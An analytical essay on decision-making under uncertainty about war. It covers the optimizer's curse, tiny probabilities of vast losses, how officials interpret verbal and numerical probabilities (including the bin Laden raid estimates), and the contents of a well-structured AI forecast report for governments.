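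Suppose the forecast of war is 2% today, and the precaution adds 1 unit of loss if taken now or 1.5 if taken next week. There is a 20% chance that next week's forecast will be 8% and an 80% chance that it will be 0.5%. Acting now has an expected loss of 3 units, 1 from the precaution and 2 from the remaining risk. If the leader waits and acts only if the forecast rises to 8%, the expected loss is 2.7, so waiting is better. But if a quarter of the risk falls in the coming week, before the leader sees the new forecast, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 3.1.

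Waiting is least useful against a secret attack. If the plotters hide their preparations well, next week's forecast will still be 2%, and the leader will pay 1.5 units for a precaution that was available for 1. Jewson and colleagues tested their method on synthetic weather data, where it led to better decisions than three simpler methods. Meteorologists can learn from a long archive how much forecasts usually change from one day to the next, but there is no comparable archive for wars between nuclear states.

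### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value, that plan will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Some estimates are too high by chance, and picking the highest favours those.

Suppose a government compares three equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 unit. The best-looking plan will on average look 0.85 units better than it is. That is nearly as much as the 1 unit that the precaution gains when the chance of war is 2%. If the plans' true values are 1 unit apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 units, and the government picks the best plan 73% of the time. These two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had put the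 overestimate at 0.22. With ten equally good plans the average overestimate is about 1.5 units, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. An AI system that can draft a hundred plans in an hour could therefore make this problem worse.

When a government watches fifty countries and responds to the highest forecast, that forecast is probably too high, even if the forecaster is well calibrated on average across countries. The same problem arises when officials consult several AI systems and quote the one whose forecast best supports their plan.

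Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose the true gains from such plans average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Plan A has an estimated gain of 3 with a typical error of 2, and plan B an estimated gain of 2 with a typical error of 0.5. The adjusted gains are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so the government should choose B.

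*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the remedy leaves some of the bias in place if it starts from a wrong assumption about how true values vary. Nobody knows how much plans for preventing nuclear war differ in value, so the adjustment is a guess. Even so, a rough adjustment is better than none, because taking the highest estimate at face value assumes that the estimates contain no error.

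### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The probability needed to justify a precaution falls as the possible loss grows. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 million units, a precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the risk is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above one in 100 million. The spread of estimates in the Carnegie workshops suggests that nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 million from one in 10 billion. A leader who always minimizes expected loss could therefore spend everything on preventing whichever catastrophe has the largest imaginable loss, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

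Ord and colleagues recommend allowing for mistakes in the reasoning behind a probability estimate. When the possible loss is vast, this can give a tiny probability too much influence over the decision, because even a slight increase in the estimate matters. But an invented catastrophe, unlike a border crisis, has no past cases from which to estimate the risk if the reasoning is wrong, so their formula gives no reason to raise the estimate.

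One reply is to apply the test for mobilization and ask for the probability under each action. A precaution against a bizarre catastrophe might also cause it. If both chances are about one in 100 million, they roughly cancel, but they are unlikely to cancel exactly. With a loss of 200 million units, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the total risk by more than five in a billion. That difference is far too small for anyone to estimate.

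The remedy for the optimizer's curse also removes nearly all the influence of an enormous claim with almost no evidence. Suppose someone estimates that a plan would gain 1,000 units, but the typical error of such estimates is also 1,000 and true gains have a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted gain is about 0.001 units. This result assumes that true gains follow a bell curve, which makes huge gains practically impossible. Losses from war don't follow a bell curve, since a few wars have killed far more people than all the rest, and a more realistic assumption would make the adjustment smaller.

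A simpler rule is to ignore any chance below a fixed limit, such as one in a million, but the result then depends on how analysts divide up the risk. A danger with a one in 500,000 chance each year is above the limit, but its weekly chance of one in 26 million is below it. A government could also ignore a thousand separate dangers that together pose a serious risk. Capping the loss counted for any disaster avoids this problem, but a leader would then spend nothing extra to prevent a disaster ten times as large as one already at the cap.

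None of these replies is fully satisfactory, but governments can still do a lot without settling the question. They can set a limited budget for risks supported by little evidence and spend it on measures that help against many of them, such as reliable communication with rival governments.

The superforecasters surveyed in 2024 put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people at about 0.05% a year, and the experts put it at 0.25%. If the losses from such a war would be 10,000 times the yearly cost of a precaution that halves the risk, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of such a war is above 0.02% a year. Both estimates are above that threshold, so the fivefold disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

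## How officials read probabilities, and how a forecast should be reported to them

A leader needs to know a forecast's probability to compare it with an action threshold, but intelligence services have usually put their forecasts in words. In March 1951 a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

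A CIA survey of analysts and policy officials found little agreement on what the same phrase meant. The most common reading was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, but only about half of each group gave a number within ten points of their group's figure. Respondents agreed more on "unlikely." Both groups most often took it to mean 20%, and about four in five people gave a number within ten points of that.

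Kent proposed assigning numbers to five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets," objected that this gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway. Kent conceded the second point.

A bigger problem for rare events is that the lowest phrase on Kent's scale covers everything from 2% to 12%, and there is no phrase for 0.2%. Official scales from half a century later had the same gap. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that "remote", the lowest term on one US scale, could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. A reader who takes "remote" to mean anything from 0% to 10% should act as if the chance were 5%, which is far too high for most nuclear risks.

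### Whether numbers mislead

Many agencies avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that numbers look more scientific than the evidence allows. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency rejected outright the use of percentages in its products. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Readers who got numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to look for further information, the opposite of what would be expected if numbers created an illusion of rigour.

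People who had to estimate the probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they answered in numbers, and the least accurate people were affected most. With an AI forecast, the machine makes the estimate and the official reads it, so the experiment supports giving officials a number. But these were survey answers, and officials may react differently when lives are at stake.

### How good officials' own probabilities are

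Officials will weigh an AI forecast against their own opinions, so the quality of those opinions matters. Studies seem to conflict on how good they are.

The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were very accurate, with about 94% of their 1,514 forecasts on the right side of 50% and a Brier score of 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities tended to be too close to 50%. They were most underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. The researchers could translate the wording of 2,013 of them into numbers, and these forecasts were also well calibrated but somewhat underconfident.

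Neither result is good evidence about rare events. In the first study, the variance of the outcomes implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened. The analysts' numerical scale also had no value between 0% and 10%, so they could not have reported a 2% risk.

Mandel and Barnes showed that raising the odds to the power 2.2 could correct the underconfidence. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, even after they rounded the results to the analysts' own scale. But the rounded version changes every 10% forecast to zero, so the unit's 10% forecast of an offensive war, quoted earlier, would have become a forecast that war was impossible. Pushing AI forecasts closer to 0% or 100% carries the same risk of reporting a possible event as impossible.

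Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found the opposite bias in a much larger group. It surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, each attending one of four colleges for mid-career staff. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and some were forecasts.

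Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were also overconfident when they used words, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

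The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region in reports for policymakers, while Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly and from intuition. This difference in effort probably explains much of the gap between their results, although the survey questions may also have been harder. An official reacting to an AI forecast in a meeting resembles the survey respondents more than the analysts.

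Brief training can partly correct officials' overconfidence. Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text about the bias found in earlier surveys, which took two minutes to read on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. This is a good improvement for so little training, but the trained group still did worse than someone who always answers 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

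Friedman also advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits a survey in which a third of the statements given a 10% chance were true, but it would be bad advice about coups, which have a base rate of about 4% a year. Someone who is unsure of a 1% forecast of a coup should move it towards the base rate, not towards 50%.

The survey also showed that the wording of a question can raise the estimates people give. Half the officials in one experiment estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110% and was above 100% for 244 of them. An official who asks only "Will they attack?" is therefore likely to get too high a number from colleagues. Asking them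 to divide 100% among an attack, a blockade, a negotiated settlement and no change makes this error harder to make.

### The odds that bin Laden was in the compound

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. According to accounts Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the head of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people at the meeting were near 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion instead of more certainty, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

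Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number, the average of the estimates weighted by how believable each is. The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, so Obama must have given extra weight to the low estimates. The lowest came from a group told to be sceptical, which was a reason to give it less weight. Friedman told the radio station WUSF (2014) that analysts should have given the president one weighted average and a separate statement of their confidence in it.

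Friedman's later survey makes Obama's figure of 50% easier to defend. If the people who said 80% and 95% were as overconfident as the officials in that study, the right probability could have been close to 50%, but if they were as underconfident as the Canadian analysts, it was above 69%. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that is weak evidence for a higher figure, because it favours 69% over 50% by a factor of only 1.4.

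The spread was useful to Obama mainly because he could ask what caused it. Morell explained that everyone had seen the same intelligence. Counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of recent successes, whereas Morell had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. They therefore disagreed about how far to trust such evidence, which Obama could not have learned from an average of 69%.

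Averaging loses even more information when analysts have different evidence, because the result stays too close to the base rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend that all analysts see the same evidence before giving their estimates.

Publishing the range of forecasts along with the average is better than publishing the average alone, but the range doesn't show the forecasters' reasoning. In summer 2026, Sentinel gave a 14% chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year, with individual forecasts from 3% to 75%. A reader called the upper end insane, arguing that Russia supplied its southern front mainly by a route outside Crimea and that making the peninsula hard to live in would not help Ukraine's army retake it. The range didn't show whether the forecaster who said 75% had an answer to these objections.

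### Probability and confidence

Intelligence reports often attach "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to a judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that these labels mix up three things, and that analysts should report each one separately from the others and from the probability.

A forecast should be reported with an account of how reliable its evidence is, meaning how much the estimate rests on facts about this case rather than on prior assumptions. A doctor might tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely simply because few people have it, or might say so after a long series of tests. The probability could be the same, but the second judgment is much better grounded. Most forecasts of rare events resemble the first because they consist largely of a base rate.

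The range of reasonable opinion is how far well-informed people could disagree. Climate scientists can have rigorous evidence and still get quite different results from different models, so a wide range doesn't always mean the evidence is poor.

The last is responsiveness, or how much the estimate might change if the leader waits for more information. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance and leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and people still disagreed, but waiting was no longer likely to change the estimate much.

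In 2007 the same distinctions led President Bush to decide against striking a building in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it was a reactor for a weapons programme, but they reported low confidence because they could find no other parts of the programme. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk.

It is debatable whether the reliability of evidence, the range of opinion and the responsiveness of a probability to new information should all affect a decision. In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser treat a dislike of ambiguous probabilities as a mistake and recommend reporting only a single probability and its responsiveness. By 2017 they also give weight to the other two, arguing that a government needs to justify using force to the public. A leader who follows the worst-case rule would also need the range of opinion.

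Officials respond to these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the US National War College three scenarios, including a hostage rescue in which the hostages had a 60% or 75% chance of being in a compound. The scenarios also varied in whether analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view. A higher probability, less disagreement and a lower chance that analysts would change their view all significantly affected support for acting. The effect of better evidence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The table shows officials' average willingness to delay and gather more information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

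| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were clearly more willing to act only when analysts both agreed and expected to learn little more. This is sensible if the analysts reached their views independently. But an AI system could report "minimal disagreement" because its five runs used the same model and read the same articles. The experiment suggests that such a report could make officials more willing to act without giving them better evidence.

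People without special training can also draw these distinctions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each of the three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they thought the evidence was unusually good and their own views were unlikely to change, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

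### What an AI forecast should include

These studies suggest that a single number such as 3% leaves out most of what a leader needs. The example below uses invented countries and figures.

| Item | Specimen report |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Country A's forces kill at least one soldier on Country B's territory in the next 90 days? |
| Forecast | 3% (3 in 100) if our government takes no new steps; 2% if it sends observers to the border. |
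| Base rate | Such attacks followed 3 of 120 border disputes since 1950 (2.5%). They followed 2 of the 20 disputes with a troop build-up (10%). |
| Evidence | Weak. We have no source inside A's government, and four of the six main news reports repeat one official statement. |
| Range | Three AI systems and four analysts gave 1% to 9%. The highest forecasts treat A's current exercises as a build-up. |
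| Main paths | A border clash that spreads, 1.5%; a planned attack, 1%; anything else, 0.5%. |
| What could change it | There is a 10% chance that A will move field hospitals to the border within two weeks. The forecast would then rise to 12%. Otherwise it would fall to 2%. |
| Record | The system has given 1% to 5% to 140 resolved questions about fighting between states, with an average of 3%. Six of the events happened, when its forecasts implied about four. Only 15 of the questions were about planned attacks, and none of those happened. |

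The base rate shows the reader how little the forecast depends on current news. The news moves the estimate only from 2.5% to 3%, which raises the odds by about a fifth, so a leader who doubts the choice of reference class should also doubt the forecast. The report also gives the 10% base rate for the narrower class, because the choice of class affects the forecast more here than anything in the news.

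The range should come from different systems and from people, not from repeated runs of one model. The report should also explain why the highest and lowest forecasts differ. In this case, an analyst who knows A's army could perhaps settle whether the exercises are a build-up.

The line on field hospitals follows a form that Friedman and Zeckhauser devised for the bin Laden case. They wrote three sample reports, each giving a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the compound. In one, analysts expected to say 60%, 70% or 80% a month later. In another, they had an even chance of learning for certain whether he was there. Of these two, only the latter gives a strong reason to wait. The possible future forecasts must average to the present one, as they do in the specimen (a 10% chance of a 12% forecast plus a 90% chance of a 2% forecast is 3%).

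The track record is the part of the report most likely to make readers overconfident. Six events in 140 questions are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6% to 9%, and 15 questions about planned attacks are far too few to assess a 1% risk. The report should still include these figures, because a leader who sees only a good overall Brier score may assume that it applies to surprise attacks. The report should also state the system's minimum probability, if it has one.

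The large effect of answer formats in public surveys is a reason to give the forecast both as a percentage and as a number of cases, which takes little extra effort. Each of the two conditional forecasts makes clear which government response, if any, it assumes.

### Whether governments use forecasts

Governments have paid for forecasting tournaments and statistical warning models for decades, but programmes that regularly give officials probabilities have been fragile. One of the main public programmes in the United States began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and then went to RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government. RAND relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, aiming to lead the world in crowd forecasts on US policy questions (RAND, 2024). RAND's *About INFER* lists three intended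 uses for government: early warning of threats, assessing risks to missions and programmes, and deciding where to put resources.

The programme was still active in spring 2026, when it settled RAND's *Will Delcy Rodríguez be President of Venezuela on 30 April 2026?* (2026), but it has since closed. The crowd's final forecast was 98% for yes, and the answer was yes. The question opened 26 days after US forces had captured Rodríguez's predecessor, so it tested whether forecasters could judge the aftermath of a surprise rather than predict one.

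According to RAND, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, and the programme scored 298 questions. A set of 298 questions would be about enough to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one if every question had been about an independent event that rare. The totals don't show whether any official changed a decision because of the forecasts. RAND's closing notice gives no reason for ending the programme.

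The intelligence world is still interested in forecasting. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose adding probability forecasts to methods that US analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, rather than replacing those methods. This is probably easier than setting up a new platform, since an agency can add a base rate and a probability to an existing report.

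AI makes such numbers much easier to produce, but Harford warns that officials who simply ask a machine for the answer miss much of the value of forecasting, which comes from experts and decision makers thinking through possible futures together. Tetlock and colleagues have also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. An agency could keep some of these benefits by having officials write down their own probability, and the course of events they think most likely, before they open the AI's report. The agency could then see where the two disagree, and after a few years it would have a record of how well its officials and its AI forecaster had each done on ordinary questions.
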